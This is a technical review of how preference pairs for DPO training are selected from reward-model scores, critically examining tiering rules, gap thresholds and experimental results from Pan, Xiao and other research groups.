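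**Ranking within each prompt** removes the arbitrary constant that a prompt's scores may contain, as well as the effect of any stretching of the scale that preserves the order. But using the tiers in an experiment requires assuming that a step in rank means roughly the same thing for every prompt. In A, "medium" and "low" are 0.3 points apart, while "low" and "worst" are 11.5 apart. In B, all five tiers fit into 0.6 points.

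The tiers Pan and colleagues used are unevenly spaced too. The average UltraFeedback scores, from best to worst, are −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54, so the step from "low" to "worst" is about five times the step from "medium" to "low". The tiers also overlap heavily across prompts, with one "best" response scoring −19.5 and one "worst" response scoring 6.28.

Their score table is also odd because the lowest "medium" score, −23.6, is below the lowest "low" score, −21.5. If every prompt had one response in each tier, in order of score, the prompt with the −23.6 "medium" response would also have a "low" response at −23.6 or below. The Open Assistant data has the same pattern. Either some prompts are missing a tier or the labels don't always follow the ranking.

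**Equal-sized bins.** The builder sorts the pool by score and cuts it into bins with the same number of responses. With five responses and five bins this is the same as ranking, but with 200 responses each bin holds 40. If the scores are normally distributed, the middle bin covers only about half a standard deviation, while the top bin runs from 0.84$\sigma$ above the mean to the maximum, typically around 2.75$\sigma$. A response near the bottom of the top bin is much closer in score to the next bin down than to the best response in its own bin.

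Xiao and colleagues argue that fixed ranking intervals don't meaningfully separate skewed or clustered scores. They instead compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores and keep the responses closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$, plus the lowest- and highest-scoring responses. They build a separate dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of these seven points.

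This rule is designed for pools of 200 responses and works badly on five. No score in a set of $n$ can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.79 when $n$ is 5, so no score can reach $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. In the example, the seven points correspond to only three responses for each prompt. Skewed scores also cause trouble. The −3.0 lowers A's mean to 7.2, so the response closest to the mean is the one at 8.5, the second worst of the five.

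For smaller pools, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the lowest-scoring of five random responses in place of one at $\mu - 2\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$, so the substitute is typically a noticeably better response. It would take about 27 samples for the lowest score to average $\mu - 2\sigma$.

**One threshold or quantile for all prompts.** A builder might call every response that scores above 5 "high quality", or take the top quarter of all scores in the dataset. This assumes that scores from different prompts are comparable, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee. In the example, all of B's responses score below four of A's five. Adding 10 to every score for B would make all five of its responses "high quality", but it wouldn't change the results of the other five rules.

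**A minimum gap.** Khaki and colleagues consider all 120 pairs that 16 responses can form and keep a pair if

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $\tau$ is a temperature and $\eta$ is the threshold. The condition requires the gap $r_w - r_l$ to exceed $\tau \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is 1.39 points when $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.8$. The threshold shouldn't go below 0.5, because the paper's algorithm tries each pair in both orders and could then admit some pairs with the lower-scoring response labeled as chosen.

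The rule assumes that one point means the same amount for every prompt. It drops near-ties like prompt B's, which seems sensible, but it also lets prompts with widely spread scores dominate the dataset. Prompt A contributes seven pairs in the example, and the −3.0 response is the rejected one in four of them. If that score is a mistake, all four pairs may be wrong. The extra pairs also complicate Khaki and colleagues' comparison with other rules, because highest-against-lowest gives only one pair per prompt. Their rule did better, but some of its advantage may come from having more data.

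*Ada-RS* (2026), a method for teaching models when to think before answering, has a softer version of the rule. It keeps each pair with probability

$$p_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{rs}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the gap, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap and $\beta_{rs}$ controls how strict the selection is. The details matter a lot here. If one computes $\Delta_{\max}$ separately for each prompt and sets $\beta_{rs}$ to 1, prompt A contributes 1.1 pairs on average and prompt B contributes 7.5. A's widest pair is so far ahead that the others almost never survive, while B's gaps are all close to its own maximum. A rule that is meant to favour large gaps would then fill the dataset with near-ties.

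### Rules in published recipes

The most common rule in these recipes is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Xiao and colleagues used the same prompts and sampling temperature as Meng and colleagues, scored the responses with ArmoRM, and increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to as many as 200.

Wan and colleagues applied the rule to mathematics. They sampled 16 responses to each of 7,500 competition problems, scored them with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, and trained a Qwen 2.5 model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They compared this fixed pool with an adaptive method that starts with three responses, estimates the mean and spread of the scores, and stops sampling when the expected improvement in the best score no longer justifies generating another response. The adaptive method reached similar accuracy with fewer samples.

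That comparison isn't quite fair, because the adaptive version also used the problems' known answers. Wan and colleagues doubled a positive score if the response's final answer was correct and halved it if the answer was wrong. They did the reverse for scores of zero or below. The fixed version used the raw scores, so some of the saving may come from the known answers.

The adjustment also makes the ranking depend on where zero falls, which is arbitrary in a Bradley-Terry model. A correct response at −1 becomes −0.5 and a wrong one at 1 becomes 0.5, so the wrong one still ranks higher. If both original scores had been 10 points higher, the adjusted scores would have been 18 for the correct response and 5.5 for the wrong one.

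Adaptive pools also make the quality of the rejected response depend on when sampling stopped. Sampling stops once the best response scores high enough, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one sampled by then. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85$\sigma$ below the mean, and the lowest of 16 is 1.77$\sigma$ below it.

Other recipes use quantiles across prompts, as Liu and colleagues did when they filtered the Magpie pairs for the first Skywork-Reward. They used separate cuts for mathematics and coding, which avoids comparing scores across very different tasks, although two mathematics prompts can still have different constants. They ranked pairs by the average of the two scores, so the gap between the scores did not affect the ranking. A pair with scores of 12.1 and −3.0 would rank just below one with scores of 4.6 and 4.6. They were choosing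 data to train a reward model, for which a hard comparison between two good answers may be quite useful.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a quantile rule for individual training examples. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter. It also asked a Llama 3 model to rate each example, on a three-point scale for general English and a two-point scale for code, and counted those with the maximum rating as high quality. The two methods often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if it counted as high quality under either one.

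Meta says that this combination had the best recall on an internal test set, meaning it caught the largest share of the good examples. But accepting anything that either filter accepts can never lower recall below that of the better filter. It can easily let in more bad examples, which recall doesn't measure. The frequent disagreement is more informative, since it means that "high quality" depended heavily on which scorer Meta used.

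### Recipes without reward-model scores

Some recent open recipes get their labels in other ways. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes labeling the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, so nobody has to score the responses. GPT-4o agreed with these labels on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's own labels, except on AlpacaEval 2. That exception matters because research on tiers relies heavily on AlpacaEval 2.

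In one test, the chosen responses came from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 1.5 billion. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model trained on these pairs did as well on average as one trained on Olmo 2's original preference data, which took much stronger models to produce.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next generation of these open models, adopts the idea. It argues that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either one, so the team paired responses that no longer helped in ordinary fine-tuning with much worse ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference data: 125,000 pairs contain one response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, a GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000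 more cover longer conversations. Instead of reward-model scores, the first large part relies on the size of the model that wrote each response, and the second relies on an LLM judge.

The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user says, more than doubled after DPO. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training on only the model-size pairs. A plausible reason is that a large model differs from a tiny one in many ways besides quality, and the model being trained learns all of those differences during DPO.

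*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that a single pair of models is also a weaker source of data than the earlier result implied. It compares the original Olmo 2 preference mix with five datasets that each came from one large and one small model, using each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The original mix raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, while the five datasets raised it by 0.55 points on average and 1.3 at best. The shortcut can work, but it isn't a reliable substitute for a varied pool whose labels are based on the responses themselves.

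### The cost in samples and scorer calls

Scoring takes one reward model call per response, so the cost depends mostly on the number of responses in the pool. The table gives the cost for 10,000 prompts under several recipes.

| Recipe | Responses per prompt | Responses to generate | Scorer calls | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, with ArmoRM | 5 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Khaki and colleagues | 16 | 160,000 | 160,000 | Up to 1.2 million |
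| Wan and colleagues, fixed pool, one round | 16 | 160,000 | 160,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Xiao and colleagues, largest main pool | 200 | 2 million | 2 million | 10,000 per dataset |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 2 | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Repeated rounds multiply these numbers. With 7,500 problems, 16 responses and seven rounds, Wan and colleagues' fixed pool required 840,000 responses and as many scorer calls. Generating the responses usually takes longer than scoring them, because a language model writes one token at a time while a reward model can process a finished response in a single pass. Builders who reuse existing responses, as Pan and colleagues mostly did, only have to score them.

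Larger pools also have diminishing returns. Generating and scoring 200 responses instead of 5 takes about 40 times as much compute and, if scores are normally distributed, raises the expected best score by about 1.6 standard deviations. More than a third of that increase comes from the first 11 extra responses.

Adaptive sampling can reduce the number of samples needed when the goal is only to find one good response. In Wan and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters needed an average of 8 samples per prompt instead of 32, and its win rate fell from 35% to 33%. However, the method has to generate samples one after another, which is slow. In a mathematics test with a smaller Llama model, generating them in batches of eight was 2.85 times faster, but it used 65% more memory and raised the average number of samples from 15.8 to 19.4.

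## What a five-tier experiment found

After sorting responses into tiers, a dataset builder has to decide which tiers the chosen and rejected responses should come from. Pan and colleagues tested this by training the same language model on different combinations of tiers. They concluded that the trained model's performance depends largely on the quality of the chosen response and much less on the quality of the rejected one. Their evidence is fairly strong on AlpacaEval 2 and more mixed on other tests, and all of it depends on treating Skywork-Reward's scores as a measure of quality.

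### The setup

Pan and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had trained to follow instructions for its Tulu 3 project, but had not yet trained on preferences. Its instruction data is public, so they could leave out prompts the model had already seen. They scored every response with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward (version 0.2), labeled five responses to each prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst, and ran DPO for two passes through the data with $\beta$ set to 0.1. At 32 pairs per update, this meant about 2,600 updates for UltraFeedback but fewer than 300 for Open Assistant 2, so the smaller dataset should change the model less.

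Pan and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the tiers. Each UltraFeedback prompt already had six responses before they added those from Mistral models, so they must have left some out, but they don't say which. The Open Assistant tiers average −3.00, −4.80, −5.32, −7.01 and −8.03 from best to worst, a spread of 5.0 points compared with 7.6 for UltraFeedback.

Pan and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and four other benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Pan and colleagues averaged each result over three runs with different random seeds, but they don't report how much the runs differed.

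### What the theory predicts

By the paper's main theorem, the model that minimises the DPO loss is the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ reweighted by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. A small $\beta$ amplifies differences between these distributions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 relative to a response equally common in both. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the optimal model imitates the chosen responses.

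Pan and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning with the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ would reach this solution. This reward measures how typical a response is of the chosen set compared with the rejected set. It reflects quality only to the extent that the two sets differ in quality, and it also reflects any other difference between them.

The formula doesn't by itself make chosen responses matter more than rejected ones, because halving a response's share of the rejected set has the same effect as doubling its share of the chosen set. Pan and colleagues explain why rejected responses might matter less by considering two rejected sets that differ only in responses that are rare in the chosen set. An invented example with four possible responses shows how the argument works and when it fails.

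| Response | Share of chosen | Rejected set P | Rejected set Q | Rejected set R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 28% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 1% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to all four responses and $\beta$ is 0.1. With set P or set Q, the trained model writes A almost every time, because A's ratio is 7 and B's is 1.4. Whether C or D is the usual bad answer makes no difference. With set R, A's ratio falls to 1.4 and B's rises to 2.8, so the trained model is about 1,000 times more likely to write B than A, even though A is the chosen response in 70% of the pairs.

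So the rejected responses matter little when they are clearly unlike the chosen ones, but can matter a great deal when the two sets overlap. Only an experiment can show which case applies to real tiers. The formula is also an idealisation, because each prompt in a tier dataset usually has one chosen response, which never appears as a rejected one. Its ratio is therefore infinite, and the exact solution would give it all the probability. Training stops long before that, so the theorem is better read as describing the direction in which DPO pushes the model.

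### Changing one tier at a time

The table shows the results for UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
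| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Moving the chosen response from the low tier to the best tier raises the win rate by 10.7 points when the rejected response is the worst one. Changing the rejected tier while keeping the best response as the chosen one shifts the win rate by at most 2.9 points. Even choosing a low-tier response over the worst one raises the model's win rate from 12.7 to 25.8, more than half of the largest gain in the table, so a model can apparently learn a lot from a mediocre answer when the alternative is bad.

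Raising the chosen tier also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses from 3.6 points to 7.6, so the better chosen response doesn't account for all of the 10.7-point gain in win rate. In the other half of the experiment, making the rejected response 5.3 points worse added 2.9 points to the win rate. At that rate, a rough estimate is that widening the gap by 4.0 points might account for about 2 of the 10.7 points.

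Pan and colleagues go further and describe "a universally climbing pattern for each of the benchmarks" as the chosen tier improves, but "universally" is too strong. Of the ten combinations of five benchmarks and two datasets, four climb at every step, one has a tie and five dip once. The dips are all smaller than a point and may well be noise, and best-tier chosen responses beat low-tier ones in all ten cases.

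They also report no steady trend as the rejected tier changes, which is right for Open Assistant. On UltraFeedback, however, AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all improve at every step as the rejected response gets worse. Replacing a high-tier rejected response with a worst-tier one adds 1.4 points on both GSM8K and IFEval, while replacing a low-tier chosen response with a best-tier one adds 1.1 and 0.9. These differences are too small to show that the rejected response matters more (1.4 points on GSM8K is about 18 problems), but the results on these two benchmarks alone wouldn't suggest that the chosen response dominates.

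The TruthfulQA column also needs caution because UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, as *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) notes. Pan and colleagues used only prompts that also appear in the Tulu 3 version of the dataset, which may have removed the test questions, but they don't report checking whether it did. Best-over-worst training raised the TruthfulQA score by 15.4 points on UltraFeedback and by only 1.6 on Open Assistant.

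On Open Assistant, the AlpacaEval 2 results follow the same pattern, with smaller differences. Raising the chosen tier increases the win rate from 15.2 to 17.0, 17.4 and then 20.9, and with the best response as chosen, it stays between 19.2 and 20.9 whichever tier is rejected. But every combination of tiers lowered the IFEval score, from 74.3 before training to between 72.7 and 66.5, with low over worst scoring lowest. The AlpacaEval judge still rated the low-over-worst model above the original, even though it had become much worse at following explicit instructions. Fine-tuning on only the best Open Assistant responses, without any rejected ones, also lowered IFEval, to 71.5, so the cause is probably the dataset and not DPO's use of pairs.

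### Separating the chosen response from the gap

To separate the effect of the chosen responses' scores from that of the gap between chosen and rejected scores more carefully, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from the original UltraFeedback responses. Four combine higher- or lower-scoring chosen responses with a large or small gap. The other two keep the chosen responses of an existing dataset and take their rejected responses from another.

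| Dataset | Average chosen score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| The same chosen responses, gap narrowed | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same chosen responses, gap widened | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

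Raising the quality of the chosen responses adds 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses is large and 7.1 when it is small. Widening the gap seems to add 4.6 points for high-quality data and 3.0 for low-quality data. Pan and colleagues say these comparisons hold the quality of the chosen responses constant, but the chosen responses in the large-gap datasets score 0.6 and 1.4 points higher. When the chosen responses are identical, a wider gap adds only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Most of the apparent benefit of a wide gap therefore seems to come from higher-quality chosen responses.

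The equal-gap comparisons have a similar flaw, because keeping the gap constant means that the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones. But the six datasets contain two better comparisons that Pan and colleagues don't discuss. The narrowed dataset has the same rejected responses as the high-quality, small-gap dataset, but its chosen responses score 0.6 points higher and its win rate is 3.2 points higher. The widened dataset has the same rejected responses as the low-quality, small-gap dataset, but its chosen responses score 3.0 points higher and its win rate is 7.9 points higher. These comparisons are probably the paper's strongest evidence for its main claim, because only the chosen responses change.

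The other benchmarks also support the claim. At equal gaps, the high-quality datasets beat the low-quality ones by 1.4 to 3.0 points on MMLU, 1.9 to 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 to 2.8 on GSM8K. Swapping only the rejected responses changed none of these scores by more than 0.9 points. This partly makes up for the weak GSM8K and IFEval results from the tiers.

*AIR* (2025) found much the same with a different setup. It controlled the distribution of gaps and grouped pairs by the score of the chosen response. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more gave a result 9.22 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Part of that difference could come from the prompts, since the cutoff may select different prompts as well as better answers. Whether a wide gap itself helps is still disputed. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, which assumes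 access to a true oracle to isolate the effect of the gap, favours wide gaps.

### When DPO turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues' other important theorem covers a special case they call online DPO, in which the chosen responses are fixed in advance and the model generates the rejected responses as it trains. They prove that this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce the responses it is given.

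The proof has two steps. When $\beta$ is small, every pair gets a weight close to one half, so the update to the model is roughly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)$$

If $y_l$ is a sample from the current model, the second term averages out to zero:

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

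Each sample pushes the model away from that sample, but these pushes cancel because the probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves the pull towards the chosen responses and a small penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The experiment agrees well with the theorem. With the best-tier UltraFeedback responses, online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6 and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8. On Open Assistant, the win rates were 19.0 and 18.7. The two methods were within a point of each other on every other benchmark, although online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons.

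It would be a mistake to conclude from this that DPO generally ignores rejected responses. The cancellation happens because the model wrote them itself, and the rejected responses in the tier experiment came from a fixed collection. One can see the difference by comparing supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback responses with ordinary DPO on best-over-worst pairs. The win rates are close, at 35.8 and 36.5. But DPO scored 64.8 on MMLU against 61.6, 77.4 on IFEval against 74.1, and 62.2 on TruthfulQA against 57.1. Both methods used best-tier responses as the ones to learn from, so the worst-tier responses seem to have been worth 3 to 5 points on these tests. (The fine-tuning runs used twice the peak learning rate, which may explain some of the difference.)

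The DPO loss also gives reason to doubt that the two methods are the same in general. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that DPO requires the chosen response to become more likely relative to the rejected one, but not in absolute terms. Both can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response, and its loss falls only when the given response becomes more likely.

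Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested the effect of rejected responses much more directly. They trained Qwen 2.5 models to write code, with correct GPT-4o programs as the chosen responses, and varied only the model that wrote the rejected programs. Every rejected program failed at least one automated test. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 59.7% of new problems when the rejected programs came from a model of its own size, and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

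Across four model sizes, programs from smaller models always worked better as rejected responses than the trained model's own failures. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' theorem that a model learns least from rejected responses it generated itself. It fits less well with the broader claim that the rejected response has little influence. Even programs that Cai and colleagues had reassigned to the wrong prompts worked better as rejected responses than gibberish of the same length. With DPO, the model was therefore learning something about the general character of the rejected programs, as well as the particular mistake in each one.

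### A small number of on-policy pairs

The highest win rate in Pan and colleagues' paper, 39.4, came from replacing 10% of the best-over-low pairs with pairs that included a response sampled from the model before training. This was higher than the win rates from best-over-worst pairs and online DPO. The original best-over-low pairs gave 34.5, and replacing 20% of them gave 39.2. GSM8K scores also rose by more than a point, while TruthfulQA scores fell by about two.

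The same change to a lower-quality dataset raised the win rate only from 25.8 to 27.7, and Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data helps mainly when the chosen responses are already good. The conclusion seems right, but the starting point is mislabeled. Its reported average chosen score, −4.18, is the medium tier's, while its benchmark results are the same as those for low over worst. If the data was really medium over worst, the starting point should be 26.7 and the gain is only 1.0.

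The 4.9-point gain on the better dataset is larger than anything the rejected tiers produced. Pan and colleagues say these datasets share the same chosen responses. If so, changing the rejected response for a tenth of the prompts had more effect than moving it from high to worst for all of them, which would seriously undermine the claim that rejected responses matter little. But the chosen responses may have improved too, because their algorithm makes the new response the chosen one whenever it outscores the old one. They don't report how often the new response replaced the old one this way.

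### Whether the chosen response sets a ceiling

Pan and colleagues call the quality of the chosen response a "knowledge ceiling" and think it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the ones it learned to prefer. Another of their theorems supports this intuition by showing that DPO never raises the probability of a good response that doesn't appear in the data. But the proof treats the probability of every response as a separate quantity. In a real network the same parameters produce all the responses, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of many other responses.

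*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes an experiment with a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. But DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned that more headings were better, and it used far more headings than any example it had seen.

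Something similar happened with general quality, in the same model that Pan and colleagues trained. The chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter version that scored 7.2. After DPO, the trained model scored 36.1, so the quality of the chosen responses clearly did not set a ceiling on its performance. Pan and colleagues' best-over-worst pairs, with strong models in the pool and a 27-billion-parameter scorer, produced 36.5, but the two scores are only roughly comparable because the prompts and test settings differed.

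The researchers in that study paired Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes in all 21 possible ways. Across eleven benchmarks, better chosen responses still brought gains, but these levelled off once the model writing the responses was about as good as the model being trained. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, a much weaker model, gave smaller gains.

This might reconcile the two studies. If the low and medium tiers are worse than the Tulu model's own answers, moving up from them should help a lot, and further improvements should help less. But the AlpacaEval results don't level off this way, since the largest step, 5.6 points, is from high to best. Pan and colleagues could easily check whether the best tier is above or below the model's own level. They already scored some of the model's answers for their on-policy experiment, but they don't report the average.

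### Which model wrote the best responses

The responses in each tier came from many sources. UltraFeedback alone contains answers from 17 language models, according to *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*. The newer version that Pan and colleagues added was built in a similar way. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the process, in which four models drawn at random from a pool answer each prompt and GPT-4o rates the answers. Some of those answers come from the model that the Tulu team was about to train. Pan and colleagues trained a model from the same project, so even their "0%" on-policy data may include a few on-policy responses.

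They don't break the tiers down by source. Stronger models probably wrote a larger share of the best tier than of the worst, because a working reward model should generally score their answers higher. If so, the tiers have the weakness of mixed pools described earlier, and the experiment can't separate the effect of better answers from that of the strongest model's style.

The problem may be worse for Open Assistant, whose pool mixes human replies with answers from Mistral models. If Skywork-Reward tends to score one of these two sources higher, the tiers partly separate human replies from model answers. This too is an inference, since the paper doesn't give the share of human responses in each tier.

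Research on safety training gives some reason to take the problem seriously. *More is Less* (2025) compared pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the better response with pairs in which the trained model wrote both and a reward model ranked them. Training on the GPT-4o pairs led to worse safety. The paper also found that when a simple classifier could very easily tell chosen from rejected responses, the language model seemed to learn superficial style instead of anything about safety.

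*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It divided the models behind UltraFeedback into strong, middling and weak groups and built 10,000 pairs from each, always using the highest-scoring response within the group as the chosen one. Overall performance after training was about the same for all three. If copying the strongest writer explained most of what DPO gains, the strong group should have done much better. But the result is also a problem for Pan and colleagues, because the strong group's chosen responses should have been better too, and this didn't help much. The groups could still have differed on AlpacaEval 2 alone, since the comparison is of overall performance.

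### What it would take to call it quality

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that reward-model scores aren't perfect estimates of human preference, but they defend using them because responses from so many sources need a common measure and because the scores worked better than the alternative. On 10,000 prompts where Skywork-Reward and an LLM judge ranked the responses differently, they say, models trained on Skywork-Reward's choices performed better. They give no figures and don't name the judge or the benchmarks. Even if the result is solid, it shows that Skywork-Reward was more useful than the judge for producing high benchmark results, not that its best tier contains the best answers.

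For this model, the study found that choosing responses with higher Skywork-Reward scores clearly improved AlpacaEval 2 results, while lowering the rejected response's score helped less. These findings are about scores. To test whether they also hold for quality, researchers could have people compare a sample of responses from neighbouring tiers without seeing the scores. If people preferred "best" to "high" 85% of the time but "medium" to "low" only 52% of the time, the experiment would in effect have had about four tiers. For mathematics and code, correct answers and automated tests could replace human judgment. Cai and colleagues used tests this way to confirm that every rejected program was wrong.

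The tiers would also have to come from a single model's answers, or each source would have to supply the same share of every tier. Response length would need to be balanced across tiers too. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the length of the trained model's answers, but not for any tendency of the best tier to contain longer responses, and Pan and colleagues don't report lengths. A second reward model with different training data could then re-sort the same responses. If the chosen tier mattered just as much under the new labels, the result would depend less on Skywork-Reward's preferences, though it would still need to be tested with a judge that doesn't share them.

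## How far apart the two responses should be

Pan and colleagues gained at most 2.9 points by making the rejected response worse when the chosen response was already in the best tier. Other experiments have found much larger effects from the gap between the two responses. A model can learn very little from pairs with nearly equal scores, and taking the rejected response from the bottom of a large pool can also hurt performance.

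### Seven points on the score distribution

Xiao and colleagues tested whether sampling more responses per prompt makes better pairs. Two of their four models were the instruction-following versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that Meta and Mistral had released. The other two were versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned themselves on public conversations. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM scored the answers, and the model then trained on pairs of its own answers.

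The usual rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, so drawing more samples should raise the chosen response's score and widen the gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.9 with pairs from two samples to 45.2 with five and 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. None of the other three models improved steadily with more samples either.

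To find the cause, the team trained each model on all 21 pairings of their seven score points (the lowest, the highest, and five between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$), with 200 samples per prompt. They then repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct only. These are the win rates from the larger pool:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
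|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

The untrained model's win rate is 23.8, so even the worst pairing helped a little. (The paper's 400-sample table gives 16.6 for the untrained model, but that is the figure for a different, trained model elsewhere in the paper and is probably a copying error.)

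Xiao and colleagues conclude that it is crucial to take the rejected response from $\mu - 2\sigma$, which seems too strong. When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, taking the rejected response from $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$ or the mean makes almost no difference. The three results are within 0.9 points of each other, and the team doesn't report repeated runs that would show whether such a difference is real. When the chosen response comes from $\mu + 2\sigma$, the choice of rejected response matters more, and 200-sample tests on all four models also favoured $\mu - 2\sigma$ in most cases. $\mu - 2\sigma$ is a reasonable default, but the table gives much stronger evidence for avoiding the lowest response and near-ties.

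The team also tried rejected responses closest to $\mu - 3\sigma$ and $\mu - 4\sigma$. With 200 samples, these gave 44.1 and 43.6, about the same as the 43.1 from the lowest response. But the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average only 2.75$\sigma$ below the mean, so the response closest to $\mu - 4\sigma$ is usually the lowest one, and these runs mostly used the same pairs as the lowest-response run.

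They do make the drop look stranger, though, because moving the rejected response from the mean down to $\mu - 2\sigma$ barely changes the result. If the scores are roughly normal, moving it down by less than one further standard deviation lowers the result by five points.

### Why the lowest-scoring response works badly

Xiao and colleagues explain the drop as overfitting caused by too large a gap. For a large pool of $n$ normally distributed scores, the gap between the highest and lowest is approximately

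$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) \approx 2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$$

In the DPO loss, the logistic function of this gap approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The loss then approaches zero, and the pair stops providing a useful signal.

The $r$ in the DPO loss is the language model's own implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, not ArmoRM's score. Even if ArmoRM's scores did enter the loss, they probably wouldn't saturate it, because they lie so close together. Shifts of 0.1 were enough to reorder whole datasets in the Skywork work, and a gap of 0.5 gives only a 62% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred.

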